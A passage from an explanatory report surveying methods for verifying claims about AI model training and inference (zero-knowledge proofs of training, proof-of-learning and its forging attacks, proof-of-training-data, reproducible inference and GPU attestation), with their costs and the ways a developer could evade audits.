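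VeriLoRA, the first system to prove such steps, takes two to four minutes per step for models of 3 to 13 billion weights. Xia and colleagues estimate that this is about a thousand times as long as running the step. Taotao Wang is an author of both papers. In their own tests, proving a step of the 13-billion-weight model on 2,048 tokens took 327 seconds and needed more memory than a 40-gigabyte A100 has. Proving one step of a 7-billion-weight model allocates about 2.9 terabytes in total, which fits on one larger card only because the prover handles the layers one at a time.

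At VeriLoRA's published speeds, proving a fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps would take between 34 and 69 hours on one card, which a company could afford. Checking is a bigger obstacle to public use. Xia and colleagues found that it took 14 to 31 per cent as long as proving, so a charity that wanted to check all 1,000 steps would need several hours on a comparable machine. Another system, VFT, addresses this by folding the step proofs into one certificate for the whole run. Its developers report that proving takes 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four 80-gigabyte cards, and that checking takes less than 0.2 seconds. The survey's table gives no model size for VFT, so these speeds don't show that it is faster than VeriLoRA.

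A proof of fine-tuning would establish less about the benefit model than the government claimed. Suppose the contractor fine-tuned an existing language model on past benefit decisions. The proof could show which decisions the contractor used, but not how the original model was trained. To show that the developer trained the model "only" on declared data, someone would also have to prove the pre-training, the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection.

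### Certifying the result instead of the history

Despite its name, zkLLMPoT (October 2026; the last three letters stand for "proof of training") avoids the training run altogether. It certifies how well a finished checkpoint performs:

1. The auditor chooses a measure, such as the average loss on a text, and a range of acceptable results.
2. The developer commits to the finished weights.
3. The auditor picks the test texts and sends them to the developer.
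4. The developer runs the committed model on them and proves the resulting score.

The developer can't tune the model to the test because the weights are fixed before the texts are known. The proof covers one forward pass and no backward pass, so the computation it requires doesn't depend on how long training lasted. Liang and colleagues estimate that a proof takes 41 to 59 seconds to generate for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for 13 billion, and less than half a second to check. They added up benchmarks of separate operations on synthetic numbers to get these times, which have not yet been confirmed by a complete audit of a real model.

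An auditor could use more specific measures than average loss, such as the difference in loss between files from two groups of claimants. The auditor could also test a single file, since an unusually low loss on it suggests that the model has memorised it. The single-file test comes closest to checking the government's claim about data, but an ordinary loss doesn't show that the file was left out of training, because a model can learn from a file without memorising it. Two models could get identical scores on every test even if only one had learned from stolen medical records. Liang and colleagues state that their protocol, unlike Garg's, does not prove that a declared learning algorithm produced the model from committed data.

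| System | What it proves | Model | Proving time | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues' protocol | Training of a logistic regression | About 1,000 weights | 600 s, plus 3,690 s to commit | Re-run by Liang and colleagues |
| Kaizen | One full training step | 10.1 million weights | 882 s | Developers' report |
| VeriLoRA | One LoRA step | 3–13 billion weights | 122–249 s | Developers' report |
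| VFT | One LoRA step, foldable into a whole run | Not given in the survey | 17–31 s | Developers' report |
| zkLLMPoT | Score of a finished model | 1.1–13 billion weights | 41–131 s | Sum of separate benchmarks |

### A blueprint for the largest runs

None of these systems can prove the pre-training of a large language model. In their 2025 study of how states could verify agreements on AI, Mauricio Baker and colleagues estimated that zero-knowledge proofs would make training about 500,000 times as expensive, according to a June 2026 paper that disputes the conclusion. In that paper, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argue that a developer could instead prove a small random sample of the run. They estimate the added cost of training at about 2 to 10 per cent. Their design works as follows:

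1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that fixes the training data, the initial weights and a machine-readable specification of one training step. The specification itself stays secret.
2. The auditor picks random records from the committed data. The developer runs one full step on them and proves it, which ties the specification to what the chips actually compute.
3. The auditor commits to a secret seed for the later challenges.
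4. During training, the chips hash six arrays of numbers in every layer at every step. The developer publishes the results as a chain in which each link includes the hash of the one before.
5. A device that the auditor has installed on the network hashes the messages passing between the machines.
6. When the run is over, the auditor signs the last link and then reveals the seed, which determines the steps, layers and individual numbers that the developer must prove.
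7. The developer reloads the weights for those steps, repeats the computation, and proves that the selected numbers are correct and match the published hashes and the network record.

The network record is needed because every other commitment comes from the developer, who could otherwise invent a consistent set of hashes for a run that never took place. However, the recording device cannot detect traffic among chips inside one machine. The timing of the seed is just as important, because a developer that knew the seed early could limit its cheating to steps the auditor would not examine. Anyone relying on the result later would therefore have to trust that the auditor had not leaked the seed. Using a public source of random numbers, chosen before the run, would remove the need for that trust, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues allow for this in a variant of the design.

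Repeating a step exactly is hard because the result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of addition. With four significant digits, 1000 + 0.4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 1001. Thousands of processor cores finish their work in a slightly different order each time, so even without cheating, two runs of the same step normally give different weights and completely different hashes. The blueprint requires settings that force a fixed order.

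Rounding also rules out the quick vector checks used for inference. They need exact arithmetic, and here A(Bv) and the reported product times v would round differently even for an honest developer. The proof instead recomputes randomly chosen entries of each matrix product, imitating the chip's rounding. If 1 per cent of a product's entries are wrong, the chance that a sample of 4,605 misses them all is 0.99 to the power of 4,605, or about 10⁻²⁰. But if only one entry is wrong in a product with 2,048 rows and 16,384 columns, the sample would find it about once in 7,000 attempts, whereas a vector check with exact arithmetic would almost always catch it.

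### How solid the estimates are

The 2 to 10 per cent figure is for a model the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, with an assumed training budget of $100 million. Most of it comes from making training exactly reproducible. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured that part on a 7-billion-weight model running on eight H100s, where the slowdown rose from 1.6 per cent with texts of 2,048 tokens to 8.2 per cent with 8,192. The rest, including hashing, is an estimate, as is the extrapolation from eight chips to the more than 16,000 that Meta used. Large runs also split individual layers across chips, and the existing settings that make this reproducible reduce the communication speed between chips by 64 to 89 per cent. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues hope to avoid that loss with software that does not exist yet.

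The 500,000-fold figure is for proving every operation, as existing systems do, while the 2 to 10 per cent depends on leaving nearly all the training steps unproved. Proving every operation is infeasible at this scale, by the blueprint's own numbers. One complete step would take 5.5 × 10¹⁸ constraints (the elementary equations in a proof), or about 170 years at the speed the paper assumes for 1,024 graphics chips. Sampling entries within the step cuts this to seven hours and about $14,000, but proving all 100,000 steps that way would still cost $1.4 billion, fourteen times the training budget.

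The paper estimates that a deployable proof of concept could be ready in about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for special verification chips. That estimate looks more like a research plan than a forecast, because the paper also lists thirteen open problems. The riskiest is the backward pass, which nobody has yet proved for a complete language model in the floating-point arithmetic that training chips use. VeriLoRA works with a rounded copy of the model and trains only the adapters. The first target is a transformer with a million weights, and the protocol will need a new design if that target can't be met.

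### What random challenges catch

If a fraction f of the steps is false and the auditor challenges k steps at random, the chance of picking at least one false step is 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ. With 1 per cent of steps false and 300 challenges, the chance is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. If only one step in a million is false, the same 300 challenges give a chance of about 0.03 per cent.

| Share of steps that are false | 300 challenges | 1,000 challenges |
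|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 99.996% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.03% | 0.1% |

These figures assume that a challenge always exposes a false step, but it does so only if the auditor examines the whole step and the error is large enough for the sampled entries to include it. At $14,000 each, 300 full-step challenges would cost $4.2 million. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest a cheaper programme, at $326,000, with only ten full-step challenges. If 1 per cent of steps were false, those ten alone would have about a one in ten chance of selecting a false step. The programme's other 10,600 challenges are shallower and help most against errors that run through many layers.

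Random sampling works well against cheating that affects many training steps. A developer that skips work to save money has to skip a lot of it to save a worthwhile amount. Sampling also catches large amounts of undeclared data. If the developer secretly trains on twice as much data as it declared, half the steps use records that are missing from the committed collection, and seven random checks of the inputs expose this with 99 per cent probability. If the extra data is only a tenth of the declared amount, 49 checks give the same probability.

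A developer could replace the model in a single false step. Partway through the run, it could substitute weights trained elsewhere on undeclared data, commit to them as if they came from an ordinary update, and train honestly from then on. Every later step would be valid, and the published hashes wouldn't show how far the weights had moved. In a run of 100,000 steps, 300 challenges would have a 0.3 per cent chance of finding the substitution. According to the blueprint's security analysis, a single well-chosen bad step will usually escape detection, and the protocol is a way to detect cheating in bulk. This is a serious weakness when a developer claims to have trained only on declared data, because hiding a particular set of records doesn't require cheating in bulk.

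The developer may not need to falsify even one step, because the basic protocol fixes the initial weights but does not show where they came from. They could be the product of an earlier, undeclared run. Deriving them from a public seed by a published rule, as in the formal statement at the start of this section, would solve this, but the paper lists it as an upgrade that still needs work. None of this establishes whether the declared records are what the developer says they are.

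Sampling can also flag honest developers. Chips corrupt a number without warning roughly once every 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours, so a run of ten million chip-hours would contain between 100 and 1,000 such errors. If each error spoils one step out of 100,000, repeating that step will not reproduce the published hashes, and 300 challenges will hit at least one spoiled step with a probability between 26 and 95 per cent. Rejecting every run with a mismatch would therefore reject many honest ones, but excusing occasional mismatches could let cheating pass as hardware error. Distinguishing the two is another open problem.

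The developer also has to store the evidence. One copy of the 405-billion-weight model takes up 810 gigabytes, so the last 100 steps fill 81 terabytes, and the whole run would fill 81,000 terabytes. A developer that keeps only recent steps must either answer challenges about those steps before deleting them or keep occasional checkpoints and recompute the steps in between. If it can't produce the data for a challenged step, the auditor has to reject the run. If the auditor drew another step instead, a cheating developer could claim to have lost the data whenever the chosen step would expose it.

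### Models and methods not yet covered

The blueprint covers only dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Many of the largest models, such as Llama 4 Maverick, are mixtures of experts, which use only a few of their many sub-networks, or experts, for each token. The choice of experts depends on the data, so the specification can't list the computation in advance. The developer would have to commit to every choice of expert at every step and prove that the model made it, with a fixed rule for ties.

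Reinforcement learning is also missing. In this later stage of training, the model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The answers used for training therefore don't exist when the run begins. A proof would have to show that the version of the model at that point in the run wrote them, using committed random choices, and that the scores were right. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest starting with tasks that a fixed rule can score, such as mathematics problems with known answers.

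One component of such a proof exists for training in which a second model gives the scores. In *VRMaaS*, Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026) prove individual scores from reward models with 1 to 8 billion weights. Each score takes 50 to 206 seconds to prove and 2 to 5 seconds to check. Proving a million scores one after another would take more than a year and a half, even at the faster rate. The proof doesn't cover the software's initial conversion of text into numbers or the weight updates that follow the scoring.

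### Compute thresholds

Some laws use the amount of computation in a training run to decide which models need closer supervision. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A 2023 US executive order, revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that such rules rely on figures developers report themselves, and that the EU, the US and the UK all lacked an independent technical way to verify them. For example, the figure for Llama 3.1 405B, about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, comes from Meta's own report.

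Total computation is one of the easier claims to prove with the blueprint's method, because a developer would have to cheat many times to understate it by a large amount. Each step's proof would add that step's operations to a running total and confirm that the total remained below the declared limit. A model wider than declared would fail the check when the developer opened the commitment to its weights, and extra steps would show up as extra messages on the network. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checks aimed only at computation would cost $15,000 to $25,000.

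Those checks count the operations of one run on machines the auditor is watching. Ansari cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on ways to stay below a threshold without misreporting anything. A developer can fine-tune an existing model, train a new one on the outputs of a larger one, or enlarge a model after its first training run. In each case, an accurate count of the last run leaves out the earlier computation. The undeclared initial weights cause the same problem, because the count also starts at zero when a run begins from someone else's finished model. Ansari classed proofs of training as "requires R&D", meaning plausible but without a working prototype.

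## What does re-running part of the work show?

A less compute-intensive way to check a training run is to keep a log of it and let someone else repeat parts of the work. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea into an algorithm, mainly to settle disputes about who had trained a model. A thief who copies the final weights does not get the training history, so the history can serve as evidence of ownership. The claim that the developer trained the benefit model only on declared data is harder to check this way, because the developer has the whole history and may be the one lying.

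### The log and the check

During training, the developer's software logs:

- the weights after every k steps;
- which records went into each batch;
- a hash of those records;
- the settings, such as the learning rate and the update rule.

Developers save checkpoints anyway, so the log adds little to the cost of training. The developer encrypts it with the verifier's key, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp, so that nobody can copy it and claim to have been first. The verifier then works as follows:

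1. She decrypts the log and checks the starting weights, which must either pass a statistical test for randomness or come with a log of their own.
2. For each epoch (a full pass through the training data), she measures how far the weights moved between neighbouring checkpoints and selects the Q largest moves.
3. She obtains the records used in those moves and compares them with the logged hashes.
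4. She loads the checkpoint at the start of each selected move and repeats the k training steps.
5. She measures the distance between her weights and the logged ones, and rejects the log if any distance exceeds a tolerance δ.

Suppose a model has two weights, recorded in the log as (1.7000, 0.4000), and the verifier's re-run produces (1.7003, 0.3996). The distance is √(0.0003² + 0.0004²) = 0.0005, so with δ = 0.001 she accepts. Jia and colleagues chose to check the largest moves because honest training mostly changes the weights in small steps, while an invented history is likely to contain a jump somewhere.

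### Why the repeated weights differ

Honest repeats of the same program can give different results, because the order of addition can vary between runs and rounding makes the total depend on that order. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, point to a feature called auto-tuning. Before a run, the software times several versions of each operation and keeps the fastest. Which version is fastest can depend on the chip and on what else the machine is doing, and different versions add numbers in different orders.

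Small differences between a training run and its repeat grow as training continues. Jia and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, then repeated the training from the same starting weights with the same batches in the same order. They measured the distance between the original and repeated models as a share of the distance between two independently trained models. It was about 0.1 per cent after a single repeated step and 96 per cent after a complete run, so an honest repeat ended up almost as far from the original as an unrelated model. Settings that force a fixed order of calculations reduced the figure for a complete run to 57 per cent, but they slowed training, lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point, and did not help on a larger network. The verifier therefore has to repeat short stretches of training and allow for some error.

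Suliman and colleagues, using newer software, got exactly the same weights when they turned auto-tuning off and repeated steps on the same hardware. The weights still differed by about 10⁻⁶ between an RTX 4090 and a V100, two Nvidia chips of different generations. A verifier who set her tolerance at 10⁻⁸ after tests on her own RTX 4090 could therefore reject an honest developer who had used a V100. The number format also affects the size of the error. For one small network, the largest error was about 10⁻⁸ in 32-bit arithmetic but nearly 7 × 10⁻⁵ in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training large models.

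### How the security claim fared

Jia and colleagues argued that faking a log would take at least as much computation as training, because someone with only the final weights would have to work backwards, and each backward step would take at least as much computation as a training step. They analysed and tested the faking methods they could think of, but had no general proof. In the same year, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, produced false logs that passed the check and took significantly less computation than training.

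*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022), whose authors include all seven from the original paper, found this counter-example weaker than it looked because it needed settings that the verifier could easily change, such as 100 steps between checkpoints and a tolerance of 10 per cent. But the paper also found false logs that took much less computation and did not depend on such settings. By the paper's count, making a false checkpoint can take about as much computation as one forward pass, while honest training takes about three forward passes per step. With 100 steps between checkpoints, the faker therefore does the work of about one forward pass where an honest developer does about 300. One kind of false log passed even when the verifier repeated every update, and another passed when she repeated the five largest moves in each epoch.

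These logs exploited the fixed tolerance and the predictable choice of steps. Fang and colleagues proposed a tolerance that shrinks with the size of the move, and it stopped every attack known at the time. They could not prove that it would stop the next one, because a proof would need answers to open questions about deep learning:

- For a given rate of accepting honest steps, a tightest tolerance exists, but nobody can work it out without a better model of how rounding errors affect training.
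- Checking some of the steps is as good as checking all of them only if a false step anywhere would show up among those checked. Nobody knows how to choose such a set, short of taking every step.
- Someone who knows the final weights might be able to construct a fully valid history more cheaply than by training. Whether this is possible depends on how training arrives at one set of weights among the many that would fit the data.

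The evidence on the last point favours proof-of-learning. Fang and colleagues had full access to the training data, but they tried and failed to construct valid training histories that led to given weights. The false logs that took little compute to make all contained steps that honest training could not have produced, so the known failures are in how the verifier checks the logs.

### Cheats who want to save money

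*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a scheme meant to make cheating unprofitable rather than impossible. It is designed for a market in which strangers train models for a reward and a blockchain records the results. The verifier repeats a few randomly chosen stages of the training run. Trainers must use prescribed random seeds, which removes most of the need to tolerate differences between the original and repeated results.

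Suppose a trainer receives 100 for a run of 200 stages that costs 80 to carry out honestly, a profit of 20. Skipping a tenth of the stages saves 8. If the verifier repeats five stages at random, she has about a 41 per cent chance of catching the trainer, who then forfeits the reward. A trainer who cheats this way loses about 13 on average. Skipping a single stage saves only 0.4 and carries a 2.5 per cent chance of forfeiting the 100, which is an average loss of 2.5.

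The verifier's work therefore stays small. In the scheme of Zhao and colleagues, the number of stages to repeat grows only with the logarithm of the length of the run, or stays constant if trainers put down a deposit comparable to the reward. Paid verifiers must be checked too, because when few trainers cheat, a verifier can approve everything without looking and still collect the fee. The scheme counters this by planting marks in the work and rewarding verifiers who find them.

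All of this assumes that a contractor gains from cheating only by saving computation. A contractor that trained the benefit model on files it had no right to use gains by hiding those files, and that gain may be far larger than the fee.

### Could other data explain the same weights?

Suppose a claimant suspects that the contractor trained the model on her medical file. The contractor could submit a log that keeps the genuine checkpoints but replaces her record with another, chosen so that the update is almost the same. Researchers call this data forging. Earlier papers had presented it as a way to deny having used any given record, and Suliman and colleagues tested whether the verifier would notice.

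Experiments on four networks with up to 5.7 million weights compared the error from forging with the error from honest repetition. When the forger had to replace a whole batch, the forging error was at least 10,000 times the largest honest error in 32-bit arithmetic and at least 100 times in bfloat16. A verifier who had measured the honest error carefully would reject such a log. But in the case the claimant cares about, where the forger replaced one record in a batch of 100 in bfloat16, the forging error was sometimes no larger than the honest error.

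The forgery was less reliable when the model still made large errors on the record. A forger also has to replace the record everywhere it occurs, so the verifier has more chances to detect the forgery when training makes repeated passes through the data, and fewer when a language model is trained on most texts only once.

One response, from Baluta and colleagues, is to accept no error, since the same seeds, software and hardware should give identical weights. Suliman and colleagues consider this unrealistic as a general rule, because the verifier may not have the original hardware. They conjecture that finding valid records that reproduce an update exactly is computationally infeasible, but haven't proved it.

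### Tying the log to its data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) examines how to check the claim that interests the public, that a given dataset produced a given model. It defines a protocol for checking this as a proof-of-training-data. Unlike proof-of-learning, such a protocol must withstand a developer willing to spend more on faking the training log than on the training itself.

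Their first tool fixes the random choices. The developer hashes every record, d₁ to dₙ, and derives the seed from all the hashes:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₙ) ∘ r).

Here H is the hash function, ∘ joins the hashes end to end, and r is a small number that the developer may choose in order to run several experiments on the same data. Public software turns the seed s into the starting weights and the order of the records. If the developer later declares a dataset that differs by one record, the seed changes and produces an entirely different order from the one used in training. Deriving the starting weights from the seed also makes it much harder to pass off weights from an earlier run as a random start. Choi and colleagues consider the statistical test in proof-of-learning too loose to prevent this.

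The other tool detects the order in which a model trained on its data. A model does slightly better on texts it has just trained on, and the advantage fades over later steps. Choi and colleagues measure this advantage as the average loss on texts held out of training minus the loss on the text being tested. If those losses are 3.2 and 3.0, the score is 0.2. The score should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on the text. They confirmed this pattern on a GPT-2 model that they trained on 8.8 billion tokens and on published checkpoints of Pythia models with up to a billion weights. The pattern was clearer in larger models but weaker near the end of training.

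This test needs only forward passes. Running it on 1 per cent of the data in every segment of the run, and checking the seed, takes about 1.3 per cent of the original training computation. Because it covers every segment, the test helps catch a developer who swaps in weights trained elsewhere. Such a swap happens at a single step, which random challenges would rarely hit. Choi's verifier has all the checkpoints, so she can see that the weights jump and that the later model has no trace of the records it supposedly learned before the jump. In the experiments, the test also exposed segments in which the developer had skipped some of the declared data.

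Undeclared data is much harder to find. The verifier cannot test the model's memory of records she does not know about, so she has to repeat training steps. In one experiment, adding 5 per cent of computer code to one segment of web text changed the weights enough for a repeat to show it. But she must first pick the right segment, and she would miss a modest addition to a few segments. Choi and colleagues accept that their method cannot yet detect copyright violations or hidden behaviour planted with a few records. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning. Re-running therefore gives weak evidence for the word "only" in the government's claim.

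The verifier also has to know that the log describes a real run and that she has seen every run. Yonadav Shavit, one of the three authors, had proposed a larger scheme to check this, intended for regulation and treaties. In Ansari's summary, firmware on each AI chip periodically saves a snapshot of the weights, hashes it, and stores the hash or sends it to a server the verifier trusts. Inspectors examine the logs of a sample of chips, and the developer supplies a training transcript to account for them. Because the two sides may be rival states, they repeat the work on a neutral cluster that both trust. The scheme depends on firmware that the owner cannot alter, which raises the same difficulties as attestation. Shavit also left designing a provably secure transcript check to later research.

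### Re-running answers

Repeating an answer takes far less work than repeating training, but honest repeats can differ here too. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab (2025) put the same question 1,000 times to a model with 235 billion weights. They got 80 different answers, even with random word choice switched off. A server processes many customers' requests together, and the size of the group affects the order in which numbers are added, which can change the result. When the team used operations whose results do not depend on group size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, these operations increased the time from 26 seconds to 42, a much larger slowdown than the June 2026 blueprint measured for training.

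When a job can be repeated exactly, a referee can settle a dispute over its result with very little computation. In *Verde* (2025), Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues have two or more providers run the same job. If the results differ, the referee compares hashes of the providers' intermediate results to find the first step where they differ, and then the first operation within that step. Each round halves the range left to search, so the referee can find one step among 100,000 in 17 rounds. The referee then runs only the disputed operation. The result is correct as long as at least one provider is honest. Honest providers must get identical numbers even on different chips, so the team also wrote a library of operations that fixes the order of addition on all of them. The referee therefore doesn't have to allow for small differences, which a dishonest provider could exploit.

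Another approach allows small differences and compares fingerprints of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider encodes the largest activations in the model's last layer, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. Storing all of that layer's activations would take 262 kilobytes for a model with 8 billion weights. The verifier runs the same model over the finished text in a single pass and compares the results. In the developers' own tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or number format and raised no false alarms. However, a matching fingerprint shows only that the model processed the text, not that it wrote it.

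*DiFR* (Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) fixes the seed for the random choice of words. The verifier can then predict nearly every token and check the answer against those predictions, so the provider has nothing extra to send. This method needed about 300 tokens to distinguish a model from a copy rounded to 4 bits almost perfectly, while activation fingerprints needed only two.

The benefit model's auditors already have its weights and could re-run a random sample of past decisions. If the department had made 5 per cent of those decisions with another model, a sample of 100 would have a 99.4 per cent chance of including at least one, and a fingerprint could expose it even where both models gave the same decision. But at 1,000 decisions a day, a monthly sample of 100 would probably leave out the claimant's decision, so she would have to ask the auditors to re-run it.

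### Who can repeat the work

| Method | What the checker needs | What the checker computes |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning | Checkpoints, settings and the records behind the selected moves | The selected training steps |
| Proof-of-training-data | All checkpoints, the training data and the code | Losses on a sample of records, and some training steps |
| Verde, as referee | Hashes from both providers and the inputs to one operation | One operation |
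| TOPLOC | The weights, the prompt, the answer and the fingerprint | One pass over the text |
| DiFR, without fingerprints | The weights, the prompt, the answer and the seed | One pass over the text |

The claimant has none of the secret items, and the methods for checking training don't give her access to them. Jia's method encrypts the log so that only one chosen verifier can read it. Choi and colleagues assume the developer trusts the verifier with its data, weights and code, and leave confidentiality to future work.

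Checking only part of a run can still reveal most of the data to the verifier. According to a formula from Jia and colleagues, a verifier who repeats one of the 390 steps in each of 200 epochs will see about 40 per cent of the records. If she repeats five stretches of 12 steps in each epoch, she will see practically all of them. If the run passes through its data only once, she will see no larger a share of the records than the share of steps she repeats.

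Getting enough processors is another obstacle. Repeating one training step of Llama 3.1 405B would take an H100 about eleven days at 400 trillion operations a second, based on Meta's figure for the total training computation and assuming 100,000 steps. The model is also far too large to fit in a single chip's memory. Choi and colleagues warn that a verifier may be unable to obtain the necessary hardware if the developer uses specialised or proprietary machines. They suggest that the developer repeat a disputed segment with more frequent checkpoints until the remaining pieces are small enough for the verifier to re-run.

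If a developer publishes everything needed to re-run part of the training, outsiders can do so without its permission. EleutherAI, the research group behind Pythia, released the checkpoints and the exact order of the training data, and Choi and colleagues ran all their experiments, including those on Pythia, on four graphics chips. A university department or a critic of the developer could do the same. People without the equipment could then compare the findings of several groups with different interests.

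When the model is secret, an ordinary person can check that the hash in an auditor's report matches the one the developer published before the dispute. That shows which log the auditor examined. But the claimant has to take the auditor's word that the auditor repeated the steps, chose them fairly and set a sensible tolerance.

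## What does a signed report from a chip show?

The department could run the benefit model on chips that sign a report of the software they loaded, instead of asking auditors to repeat past decisions. These reports, called attestations, come from a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that the machine's owner and operating system cannot look into or alter. Most phones contain a small one, which guards data such as the owner's face template. Server versions, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine, a computer simulated in software with its own operating system. Nvidia added a version for its H100 graphics chips. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) lists half a dozen companies that already sell answers from models running inside TEEs.

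### From the factory to the verifier

Attestation relies on digital signatures. A private key produces a signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of Nvidia's system, and Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, describe how an H100 proves what it is running:

1. At manufacture, Nvidia fuses a secret into the chip and certifies a public key that identifies the device.
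2. Each time the chip starts, it hashes its firmware, the built-in software that controls it. These hashes are called measurements. The chip derives a pair of attestation keys from the secret and the measurements, and signs the public one with its identity key.
3. The verifier sends the chip a fresh random number.
4. The chip puts the measurements and the random number into a report and signs it with the private attestation key.
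5. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates from the attestation key up to Nvidia's root key, and asks an Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any of them.
6. The verifier checks the signature, downloads Nvidia's reference values for that version of the firmware and driver, and compares every measurement with them.

The random number stops the department from sending a report that it saved before it changed the software. A claimant who reads the report later did not choose the number, so she needs other evidence of the date, such as a timestamp from an independent service. The signature is still evidence for her, whereas a recording of an interactive proof would not be.

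Server processors follow similar steps. Their software loads in stages, so they chain the measurements. If m is the current value and s is the next piece of software, the new value is the hash H(m ∘ H(s)), where ∘ again joins two values end to end. A later program can't erase the trace of an earlier one, because it would have to find an input that brings the chain back to the approved value.

### Two chips and one set of weights

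A server for a language model needs a processor to run the operating system and serving software, and a graphics chip to multiply the matrices. Schambach and colleagues describe an arrangement in which software inside the protected virtual machine challenges the graphics chip and checks its report. The two chips then agree on a shared key and encrypt everything that passes between them. The processor's report covers the software that made this check, so an outsider who accepts that report can trust the graphics chip too. Without this link, the department could pair a genuine report from one machine with work done on another.

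Schambach and colleagues add a separate service that also runs in a TEE. It collects both reports, compares them with a policy set by the model's owner, and only then releases the keys that decrypt the owner's files.

Neither report identifies the model. The graphics chip's report covers its firmware and driver, and the processor's report covers what the virtual machine loaded as it started. The weights usually arrive later, as a data file, so a server could return two valid reports and then run any weights. To prevent this, the measured software has to hash the weights before it uses them. For the benefit model, it could read the weights W and the random number r, compute COM(W, r), and write the result into a signed report, where anyone can compare it with the published commitment C. It would have to do the same for the department's hidden instructions and the settings for random word choice.

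One advantage of attestation over a proof of inference here is that the report concerns the run that produced the decision, in the chip's ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Nobody has to convert the model to whole numbers or wonder whether the converted copy would have decided a borderline claim differently.

However, a measurement records what loaded and may not show what happened later. Schambach and colleagues point out that an administrator of Kubernetes, a widely used program for managing servers, can open a session inside a running protected virtual machine and read its data. The report from start-up would still be valid. Their system therefore gives the keys only to the measured application and turns off the functions that copy its memory.

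A hash also identifies a file without showing what the file does. Google signs the firmware for its protected virtual machines but has not published the source code, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 review whose author works at Ritual, a blockchain company that uses TEEs. Outsiders can confirm that a machine loaded the firmware Google intended, but they would have to reverse-engineer it to learn what it does. The benefit model's auditors would need the serving software's source code. They would then have to build the program themselves and confirm that its hash matches the published one.

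### What the protection costs

TEEs need much less extra computation than proofs because the chips run the model in the normal way, and most of the extra work is encrypting the data that passes between them. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) compared the same models with and without the protection. On an H100, a Llama model with 8 billion weights produced 132.4 tokens a second without it and 123.3 with it, a loss of just under 7 per cent. Several of the researchers work for Phala Network, which provides TEE services, but an ETH Zurich study, *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, 2025), found a similar loss of 4 to 8 per cent.

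Schambach and colleagues measured a far larger loss, between 35 and 63 per cent, for an 8-billion-weight Llama model on an H200. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, June 2026), a set of measurements by the company Confidential.ai, points to a likely reason. On Nvidia's B200 chips, every command from the processor to the graphics chip took about 12 microseconds longer with the protection on. One common serving program sends about 185 commands for each step of text generation, which adds 2.2 milliseconds. Without protection, a step took 4.5 milliseconds for a model with 9 billion weights, so the protected server lost a third of its speed. Bundling the commands removes most of this delay. A fixed delay per step would also explain why the loss that Schambach and colleagues measured shrank as the server handled more requests at once.

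| Source | Chips | Work | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | One H100 | Llama, 8 billion weights | 6.9% |
| Zhu and colleagues | One H200 | Llama, 8 billion weights | 8.8% |
| Zhu and colleagues | One H100 | Llama, 70 billion weights | About zero |
| Chrapek | H100 | Language-model inference | 4–8% |
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200 | Llama, 8 billion weights | 35–63% |
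| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, standard software | Qwen3, 8 billion weights | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four or eight B200s, well configured | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion weights | 1.5–3.6% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training models of 41 to 43 billion weights | 10–13% |

Asad and Grunseid took the security of the chips as given, and did not measure how long the attestation itself takes.

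Even the worst slowdown in the table is small compared with that of a zero-knowledge proof. Losing 63 per cent of the speed means the work takes 2.7 times as long, while for one layer zkLLM took about 250 to 340 times as long as the plain computation. Proving the department's 1,000 daily decisions would occupy ten A100s, while a single protected H100 could make the same decisions in a few minutes.

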